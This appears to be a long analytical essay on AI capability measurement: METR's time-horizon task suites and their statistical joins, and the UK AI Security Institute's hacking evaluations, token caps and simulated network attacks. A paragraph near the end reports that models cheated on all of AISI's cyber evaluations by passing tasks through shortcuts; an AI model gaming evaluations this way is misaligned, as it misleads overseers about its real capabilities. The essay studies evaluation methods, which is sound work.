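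### A tilt in the line

The horizons of the two weakest models fell under the new suite, while those of the five stronger models rose. These large changes nearly cancel out, so the seven new horizons are on average only 4% lower than the old ones on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who calculated only this average shift would have missed the changes and concluded that the suites were practically interchangeable.

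Fitting a slope as well as a shift brings this out:

ln(new horizon) = a + b × ln(old horizon)

For the seven models, b is 1.26, with a 95% interval from about 1.08 to 1.45. The constant a cancels when two models are compared, but b does not, so if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it is about 2.4 times as long on the new one. The growth rate over time also rises by a factor of 1.26. The task change left the average level almost the same and changed the slope, the reverse of what Kwa and colleagues had expected from a new sample of tasks.

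The evidence for the tilt depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4, which are hardly independent of each other. Without them, b falls to 1.03, and the estimates for the remaining five models simply rise by an average of 23%. Five models over so short a range cannot settle whether there is a tilt, because the interval for b then runs from about 0.6 to 1.5.

GPT-4's horizon is also in the range where estimates are least stable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the new suite and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model of GPT-4's strength has about the same chance on a 4-minute task as on a 15-minute one, so a small change in its results can greatly shift the task length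 at which its estimated success rate is 50%. The 57% fall in GPT-4's horizon, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, may therefore reflect a much smaller difference in performance. When Nguyen and Fithian used a curve that could flatten over this range, the horizons of models in it changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's intervals.

The trend is also steeper on the new suite without those two models. For models released since 2024, a group that excludes both, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one.

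Part of the tilt may come from correcting an old error. A strong model loses a success when a task's scoring is broken, while a weak model would have failed the task anyway. Repairing such tasks therefore raises the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones. If this explains part of the tilt, the old suite had been understating recent progress. Comparing the models' horizons on only the 102 unchanged tasks would help check this, because a tilt that disappeared on those tasks would have to come from the additions, removals and repairs. METR did not include this comparison in its announcement.

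### One changeover, several doubling times

METR reported the trend over three periods.

| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for three early models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The full-period figures agree, although the others do not. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept the old ones and combined them with the new estimates for later models. The two trend lines therefore share their first three points, which lie far to the left of all the others and so strongly affect the slope.

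A rough calculation from end points shows that the change of suite affects the recent trend more than the long-term one. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with a horizon of 2 seconds, and Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one. That makes 13.1 or 13.2 doublings, or one every 189 or 187 days. From GPT-4 0314 to Opus 4.5, the old suite shows 5.7 doublings and the new one 6.5, so the doubling time drops from 172 days to 151. Lower estimates for GPT-4 have little effect on the slope of the long-term trend because GPT-4 is near the middle of it. They do bend it downward there, and METR found that the joined trend was slightly less straight than the old one.

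Joining the series was reasonable. GPT-2's estimate depends entirely on the 66 tasks that take seconds, and the new suite has the same number of these, so a rerun would probably have changed little. The 196 days may well be a fair average for the whole period. But the match between the two figures does not show that the suites agree, because the figures could differ only over the later part of the line.

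The comparison since 2023 has a weakness too, because the two trends come from slightly different sets of models. METR had measured fewer models on the new suite, and that alone could have changed the slope. The effect seems to have been small, since lines fitted to only the seven models in the earlier table give doubling times of 174 days on the old suite and 138 days on the new, again a ratio of 1.26.

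The size of the change depends on how one expresses it. METR wrote that progress was 20% more rapid on the new suite. In fact the doubling time became 21% shorter, which makes the rate of growth 26% faster:

131 / 165 = 0.79, but 165 / 131 = 1.26

On the old suite horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year, and on the new one about 6.9-fold.

METR also noted that 131 days falls within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but cautioned that this interval, too, assumes an entirely new set of tasks. It is therefore unsuitable for comparing two suites that overlap so much.

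These differences add up in a forecast. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. A horizon of 320 minutes must double about five times to reach it. That takes 21 months at the new rate, 27 at the old suite's rate since 2023, and 32 at the rate for the full period.

Forecasters have to choose among these trends, and the labels can mislead them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper that models how AI might speed up its own development, gives doubling times of both 196 and 131 days as results of the new suite. It uses the 131-day figure, which makes its growth rate for time horizons 1.5 times as high as the 196-day figure would. But the 196-day figure depends on three models that METR measured only on the old suite, and the paper quotes it with the interval METR calculated for the old suite, 162 to 223 days.

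### Separating the tasks from the software

At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The new software alone could have changed the scores, as the new booklets did in NAEP.

To find out, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, then ran three of the five on the new tasks with both. For those three models, the results cover every combination of tasks and software (horizons in minutes):

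| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | — | — |

On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. On the old tasks, three horizons were lower under Inspect and two were higher. On average, they were about 6% lower under Inspect, which is well within the noise for five models. METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference.

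METR judged that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. That seems right for the trend as a whole, since the software's effect did not consistently grow or shrink with a model's strength, but it is less reliable for individual models. GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by a third when only the software changed, as much as GPT-4 0314's fell between the two suites. Sonnet 4.5's rose by a third even though its success rates under the two programs did not differ significantly, so random variation between runs can evidently move a horizon by that much.

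The full set of combinations also shows the risk of relying on one comparison. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria but by 53% with Inspect, because o3 happened to score low on the old tasks with Inspect.

METR ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria, so the switch to Inspect cannot explain its 35% drop. GPT-4o fell by the same proportion when METR kept Vivaria and changed only the tasks. These two results make it likely that the new tasks are harder for models of that generation than old tasks of the same length.

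### METR's lesson about choosing tasks

METR's explanation for the faster trend is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had added tasks without rigid criteria for which ones to include. The original paper described the suite as covering skills needed for research or software engineering, and METR had set out further principles elsewhere, but none of them fixed how many tasks of each kind the suite should contain at each length. METR considered the new suite an improvement that justified slightly changing the quantity it estimates. It also wrote that the update had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks.

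Developers of school tests write a blueprint that fixes the share of each topic and question type, then build every new version of the test to match it. METR had no such blueprint, so it could not tell how much of the tilt came from better tasks and how much from a different mix of tasks.

The mix of tasks matters because so few tasks determine any one horizon. Barry considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the results, larger than any choice of statistical method, and estimated that it was often a factor of two in either direction. METR keeps about 85% of the new suite private and has published the other 34 tasks, asking developers not to train on them. As a check, Barry recalculated every model's horizon from the private tasks alone. Most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7.

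METR had no evidence that Opus 4.6's higher scores on the public tasks were anything but genuine. Contamination was the most obvious alternative explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. In these tasks a model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at such work. Comparing scores on the public and private tasks revealed the gap but could not explain it, because the two sets differed in kind as well as in secrecy.

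### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had been in its calculations from the start. Its curve-fitting software had included a regularization term that penalized steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties to avoid fitting noise, but METR had no good reason for this one. It made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted.

Flattening the curve raises a strong model's horizon and lowers a weak model's. A strong model solves most of the suite, so a flatter curve that still has to match those successes crosses 50% at a longer task. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% at a shorter task. By flattening the curves, the mistake had made growth look too fast. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

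METR corrected the whole series without testing any model again, because it had kept the result of every attempt and could refit the curves used to calculate the horizons. The corrected series included GPT-4 0314, which METR could no longer run. If METR had stored only the final horizons, the withdrawn models would have kept their uncorrected values while new models received corrected ones, creating another break in the series. The figures in the January announcement, including the 131 days, predate the correction.

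Barry then fitted other curves to the same data and found that the choice of curve matters most for the strongest model. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In one test he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening its curve, and because no task was longer than 30 hours, there was little data at the other end to constrain it.

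### Two published data sets

METR shows both series on its results page, labelled by version, next to a dated log of changes. The old series runs from GPT-2 to models from November 2025. METR has also published its analysis code and the run-by-run results from both suites, so readers can recalculate the old scores.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counted 41,629 runs in the old release and 24,008 in the new, with 1,707 in common. Zhao's fits differ from METR's, partly because they leave out tasks that a model attempted only once. On the old suite, Zhao estimates a horizon of 132 minutes for Opus 4.5, against METR's 289. On the new suite, Zhao's estimate is 294, close to METR's 320. The change of suite therefore more than doubled the model's horizon in Zhao's fits but raised it only 11% in METR's. GPT-5's horizon also roughly doubled in Zhao's fits, from 121 to 241 minutes.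 The strongest models' horizons rise in both analyses, but the size of the rise depends on the details of the fit.

Zhao mainly asked whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task. A success curve alone cannot answer this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk rises, falls or stays constant. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Given Zhao's assumptions, runs from separate batches ruled out a constant or falling average risk for all five of the strongest models on the old data, and for three of the five models with enough such runs on the new data. When Zhao used only the new suite's tasks that people had timed, and compared all runs, the result no longer held for any of the ten leading models. With the same restriction on the old suite, it held for three of the five. The finding therefore depends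 on the choice of suite and on the source of the human times.

Other results changed less between the two suites. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who analyzed the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. On average, the usual horizon was 2.33 times as long as this on the old suite and 2.39 times as long on the new one. The ratio of two horizons measured on the same tasks seems to depend less on the choice of tasks than the horizons themselves do.

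METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. METR introduced much longer tasks that November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported its next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

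## METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR knew in January 2026 that its enlarged suite would soon be too easy. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the suite, reported that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks and that building harder ones was a priority. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a second, harder set, TH2. For more than half of the intervening ten months, METR could not measure the leading models reliably. It therefore had to join the new tasks to the old ones in the range where the old ones gave the poorest measurements.

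### A suite without an upper limit

METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the interval spanned 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days. Its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

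To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, because without failures there is no upper limit on the estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counted 19 software tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five.

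METR's method for calculating intervals shows why five failures are too few. Its software redraws the tasks and runs at random, with repeats, and refits the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If the software redrew just these 19 tasks, about 2.4% of the draws would contain at most one of the five unsolved tasks. The upper end of the interval depends on the highest 2.5% of the results, so it comes largely from draws with almost no evidence of what the model cannot do.

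Running Opus 4.6 more often on the same tasks would have done little to narrow the interval. Only more tasks of the right difficulty can narrow it much. Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs of one model on one task and found that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

The May notice about measurements above 16 hours came with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. A lower limit is hard to use in a trend, because an analyst who plots it as 16 hours will underestimate growth if the true horizon is longer.

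The chart then stopped gaining new models. In September METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without horizons, and Mythos Preview was still the last point on the plot when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it in October. Saturation may not explain every missing model, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. At the growth rate METR reported in November, horizons would have grown to about three and a half times their length between the May notice and the new results.

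The METR researcher had expected this kind of trouble. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, the researcher no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and doubted that METR's evaluators could build harder tasks in time.

### The result across both sets

The longest tasks in TH2 take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 30 hours in the old suite. Across both suites, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is roughly tenfold growth in a year, or about fiftyfold and fivefold at the two ends of the interval.

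This result is consistent with both recent rates from the January suite, 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. It therefore gives no sign that the trend broke, but it cannot show which rate has continued. The interval excludes the 196 days that METR had given for the period since 2019.

The new tasks help forecasters most by making longer horizons measurable. Kwa and colleagues' milestone of one working month, 167 hours, was once far longer than the longest task, but TH2 now has tasks of that length. A model with a 16-hour horizon needs 3.4 doublings to reach the milestone, which would take about 12 months at the new rate, or 7 to 17 months across the rate's interval.

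TH2 may not stay reliable for long either. The January suite became unreliable at 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. If the same proportion holds for TH2, it will become unreliable at about 107 hours. At the new rate, models would reach that level about ten months after reaching 16 hours. Mythos Preview had probably reached 16 hours by May 2026, so METR could need another set of tasks by the spring of 2027.

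### Human time as the link

The time humans take to complete tasks links TH2 to the January suite, but this link is valid only if tasks of the same length are equally hard in both sets.

A direct test would be to run the same models on both sets and estimate each model's horizon separately from each set. Few models are suitable. Suppose β, the rate at which success falls with task length in METR's curve, is 1. GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes on the January suite, should then pass only about 7% of 50-hour tasks, too few to give a good estimate of their difficulty. Opus 4.6 should pass about 19%, which is more useful, but the interval for its horizon, 5 to 66 hours, allows for anything from 9% to 57%. Nearly any score on the long tasks would agree with its old result, so agreement would be weak evidence for the link between the two sets.

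The delay made this problem worse. The models that can do enough of the long tasks to give useful results are the ones that the January suite measured badly. More tasks of 8 to 40 hours could have linked the two suites.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the January suite, or about 66 tasks, and used an expert's estimate instead. It used such estimates for 84% of the tasks of eight hours or more and about a fifth of the shorter ones.

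Measuring human times takes even more work for TH2. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work, or 20 working weeks, and some attempts might fail. As a result, few of the long tasks have measured human times, and the times used to link the two sets are partly guesses.

Random errors in these guesses partly average out over many tasks, but a shared bias does not. In an invented example, the leading horizon grows from 5 hours, measured on tasks that people have timed, to 50 hours a year later, measured on tasks with estimated times.

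| Estimated times of the long tasks | True horizon after a year | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 hours | 3.6 months |
| Twice as long as they should be | 25 hours | 5.2 months |
| Half as long as they should be | 100 hours | 2.8 months |

A twofold error is plausible, since Barry found that single estimates can be off by a factor of four or more. A bias shared by all the estimates should be smaller. But if the same few experts estimate most of the long tasks and tend to be too optimistic or too cautious, their errors will not be independent.

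### Errors that cancel

METR treats each task's human time as an exact number. Nine days after the update, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the effect of errors in these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis allowed for the small number of people who had timed each task, their failed attempts, and the tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

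The horizons were less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider when the analysis included the uncertainty in human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

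Both findings follow from METR's use of logarithms, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the trend line without changing its slope. Failed attempts could change the slope slightly. Even if the strongest models had gained 47% and the weakest 28%, the difference would be a fifth of a doubling, or about three weeks of progress.

The check is good evidence against the common worry that METR's reported growth comes from treating uncertain human times as exact. It is less reassuring about the join, because an error that affects only the long tasks does not cancel out. ErnestScribbler identified one possible error, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it with the available data. Those people would finish faster than average, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and METR would underestimate growth.

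A small difference between testers would change the doubling time only slightly. Suppose that with every tenfold increase in task length, the testers took a fifth less time relative to an average tester, so that METR recorded an eightfold increase. A reported doubling time of 3.6 months would then be 3.25 months if tasks were measured by an average tester's time. The bias could be larger in TH2, because few people may be able to complete a 200-hour research task.

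### Equal ratios and unequal steps

Even if METR knew every human time exactly, a doubling at one point on the scale might represent a larger gain in ability than a doubling at another. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR thought that relaxing this assumption was relatively unlikely to move horizons outside their intervals. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed it by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve f:

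L = α − β × f( log₂ t )

As before, L is the log-odds of success and t is the human time. Each model has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all models. If f is a straight line, the formula is close to METR's.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. It predicted those results better than a straight line did on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

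For the strongest models the two kinds of curve nearly coincide, so the reanalysis does not overturn the horizons of recent models. Its importance for TH2 lies in what it implies about tasks longer than 30 hours, where the January suite had no data. The formula gives the effect of a change in slope:

doublings of the horizon per month = monthly gain in α / ( β × slope of f )

Suppose ability grows at a steady rate that doubles horizons every 3.6 months. If f is half as steep beyond 30 hours, the doubling time drops to 1.8 months as models enter that range, even though ability is not growing any faster. If f is twice as steep, the doubling time rises to 7.2 months and progress seems to slow. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line, and they warn that checks that assume a straight line will not detect a bend. They recommend plotting each task's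 estimated difficulty for AI against its human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

This criticism is compatible with ErnestScribbler's result, because ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the recorded hours affect the trend, while Nguyen and Fithian examine how much ability an additional hour represents. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a stable doubling time in hours does not establish that ability has grown at a constant rate.

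They also found that ability can be tracked without converting it to hours, by plotting α directly. After a simple rescaling, their estimates of α matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than their own time horizons gave. METR's chart may therefore show a general ability score expressed in minutes. This supports METR's ranking of the models and the overall shape of its trend, but not forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks, which depend on the conversion to hours.

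The November update also includes a combined capability index, the MCI. In principle, an index of ability does not need human times, because researchers can estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, so errors in human time estimates would not affect it. Linking old and new tasks would instead require enough models or tasks in common, and an index score has no everyday meaning comparable to a day or a month of work.

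### Tasks that require judgment

The tasks that TH2 adds to the January suite are more open-ended as well as longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some of them test the judgment that AI research requires. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

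The models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR placed models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If METR had recorded only whether a design was useful, every model would have scored zero, showing no trend. Graded scores reveal the improvement, but they depend on graders applying the same standard from year to year. METR could check this by mixing some old designs, unlabelled, into each new batch. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

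Pooling judgment tasks with the others would change what the time horizon measures. Even the software tasks added in January changed it slightly, and the effect of judgment tasks could be much larger. Suppose a model passes 60% of software tasks of a certain length. If a quarter of the tasks at that length now require judgment and the model passes none of them, its overall rate falls to 45% and its horizon drops below that length, although the model has not changed.

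If the judgment tasks are mostly long ones, the pooled trend will also bend downward just as models reach them. Analysts could mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress. The reverse could also happen, because not all long tasks are hard for AI. The METR researcher noted that well-specified goals had already let agents write a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Reporting software and judgment tasks as separate series would avoid both problems, but each series would have fewer tasks and wider intervals.

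Outside software, the time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found little relation between human time and difficulty for tasks about understanding video. In such a domain, a model may pass long tasks about as often as short ones, so a 50% horizon is of little use to forecasters.

The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work being measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of the two ranges, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months but remained far below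 the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview in May.

The comparison is rough, since the models came from different companies, and Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap means. Models may be worse at work whose results are hard to check. Part of the gap may also come from how the task lengths were measured. METR's testers start each task with little background, and METR says that professionals who know the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's testers a full day. Evaluators who want to add real research tasks to METR's scale would first have to find out how long METR's testers take to do them.

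## The UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading AI models, often before their release. It does not publish the tasks it uses to measure hacking ability, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from recalculating its results the way Zhao recalculated METR's. Between November 2025 and December 2026, AISI cut its estimate of how long hacking ability takes to double, ran out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and turned to simulated company networks, which do not share a scale with the earlier tasks.

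### The narrow cyber suite

AISI's main series comes from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI describes the method in a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Like METR, AISI measures each task by how long it would take a human and estimates each model's time horizon from its successes. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

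AISI reports the horizon at 80% success instead of 50%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. On a curve like METR's with a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The choice of success level doesn't affect the doubling time if every model's curve has the same slope, and AISI's first estimate of the doubling time was the same at both levels.

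The November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months. In February 2026, AISI estimated it at 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

### New models or a new method

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used both figures in late November when he called for an international agreement on AI, and it links the lower figure to newer models. Newer models probably explain much of the change, but AISI did not say in its post how much, or whether it had rerun older models or altered any tasks between the two estimates.

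When AISI left out any single model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If one new model had caused the whole revision, leaving it out would have brought the estimate back to about 8 months. So either several new models caused it, or AISI changed something else, such as the tasks, the test conditions or the period covered.

The two estimates may have different starting dates. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), but AISI gave no starting date for the November estimate. If it was also late 2024, horizons would have grown by 1.5 doublings in the first twelve months, at the old rate, and by 3.2 doublings after fifteen months, at the new one. The newest models would then have had to more than triple the horizon in about three months. On METR's scale, the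 leading horizon slightly more than doubled over roughly the same months, from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. New models alone could therefore explain the revision only if hacking ability had grown unusually fast. An earlier starting date for the November estimate would explain it more easily.

AISI could settle the matter by publishing the doubling time for the models it had in November, measured with February's tasks, settings and starting date. Any difference between that figure and 8 months would come from the change in method, and any difference between it and 4.7 months would come from the new models.

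METR's published results support the February figure. AISI calculated from them that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's chart of the new results includes trend lines for both of its earlier estimates.

### The Lyptus series

An independent series from Lyptus Research shows how much the choice of period can affect the estimated doubling time. The Decoder reports that Lyptus estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. This length grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, in 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024 on. Both figures come from the same results, so the difference, which is larger than AISI's revision, is due entirely to leaving out the older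 models.

Few tasks are both easy enough to distinguish GPT-2 from its predecessors and hard enough to challenge Opus 4.6. Lyptus used separate sets of tasks for weaker and stronger models and placed them on one scale by how long the tasks take humans. Its link between the sets therefore has the same weakness as METR's link to its longer tasks. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, horizons grew by 8.6 doublings in seven years. If the harder sets were mismatched with the easier ones by a factor of two, the true growth would be one doubling more or less, and the doubling time would be between 8.8 and 11.1 months. A mismatch of the same size within the period since the start of 2024 would matter more, because horizons have doubled only about 4.4 times since then. The estimated doubling time of 5.7 months for that period could then be anything from 4.6 to 7.4 months. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months falls inside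 that range, so the two series agree about as well as one could expect.

Levels are much harder to compare than growth rates. Peters (2025) pooled five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to Lyptus's recent figure. But Peters put the best models of June 2025 at only 6 minutes, in tests that allowed a single attempt. An analyst who joined that point to Lyptus's 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 would get five doublings in eight months, a doubling time of 1.6 months, which neither series supports.

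The latest models also lie above both of Lyptus's trend lines, according to 4o4 AI, which summarises the newsletter Import AI's account of the study. Even the 5.7-month figure may therefore understate the most recent pace.

### What a fixed budget preserves

AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work. AISI says it keeps the budget constant so that results are comparable over time, and that without a cap the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

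In effect, the cap holds one test condition constant, as NAEP did with its repeated blocks of questions. The series therefore measures what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, but real attackers can buy more. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the recent rate of growth that Lyptus found, models limited to 2 million tokens would take ten months to improve that much.

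The cap affects the trend because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so it shortens their horizons by a larger proportion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that raising the cap changes how fast the frontier appears to move. As an extreme case, extra tokens might not have helped the models of late 2024 but might have lengthened the horizons of early 2026 models as much as they lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's. Horizons measured with the larger budget would then have grown by about 5.0 doublings in fifteen months instead of 3.2, and the doubling time would be 3.0 months instead of 4.7. The true effect is probably smaller, since older models would have gained something too.

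A second difficulty is that models can improve under a token cap just by wasting fewer tokens. If last year's model needed 4 million tokens for a task and this year's needs 2 million, the result changes from failure to success under a cap between those figures. An attacker with a large budget could have completed the task with either model, so for them the newer one only lowers the cost.

In a July 2026 note, METR reasonably argues that a plain score is good enough if spending more would barely change it, but that the measure has to account for spending if more would raise the score a lot. Hacking tests are clearly the second kind. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

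AISI could raise the token budget without breaking its series by giving each model 50 million tokens and recording how many it had used when it succeeded. AISI could then score every run twice, once in full and once counting only successes within the first 2.5 million tokens. This works as long as the model does not pace itself according to its budget. Such an evaluation can use a lot of tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes one with five runs on each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens a run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. It also found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Short runs could therefore keep older models in a series with fewer tokens, though they would not show how those models perform with a large budget.

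### Full marks on the longest tasks

By May 2026, models were failing too few tasks even with the token cap. The longest task in the narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

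Results like these put almost no upper limit on estimates of either model's horizon. METR had the same problem with Mythos Preview that month. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were a temporary departure from it or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI might have kept the tests useful for longer by lowering the token cap. At 500,000 tokens, the strongest models would presumably fail some long tasks again, and AISI could rescore its old runs at the same limit if it had kept the records. But the resulting series would be even less informative about what a determined attacker could do.

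Cheating may also have inflated the success rates. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes a task by a shortcut gets credit for an ability it has not shown. If stronger models find more shortcuts, part of the measured growth in their horizons will come from cheating. AISI could correct the series for this too from stored records, without rerunning any model.

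### From single exercises to whole networks

AISI had already begun to use a more demanding test, which it calls a cyber range: a simulated company network on which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. AISI ran seven models on its first two ranges before Mythos Preview arrived. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* gives its length as 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a person around 20 hours.

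AISI scores The Last Ones by the number of steps a model completes, from 0 to 32, so it can rank models that never reach the end. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. With only two cyber ranges, AISI did not try to convert these results into time horizons.

Zero Energy, the third network in the table below, is the hardest range AISI has built. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and, unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a weak route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the first results on 1 December.

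| Network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
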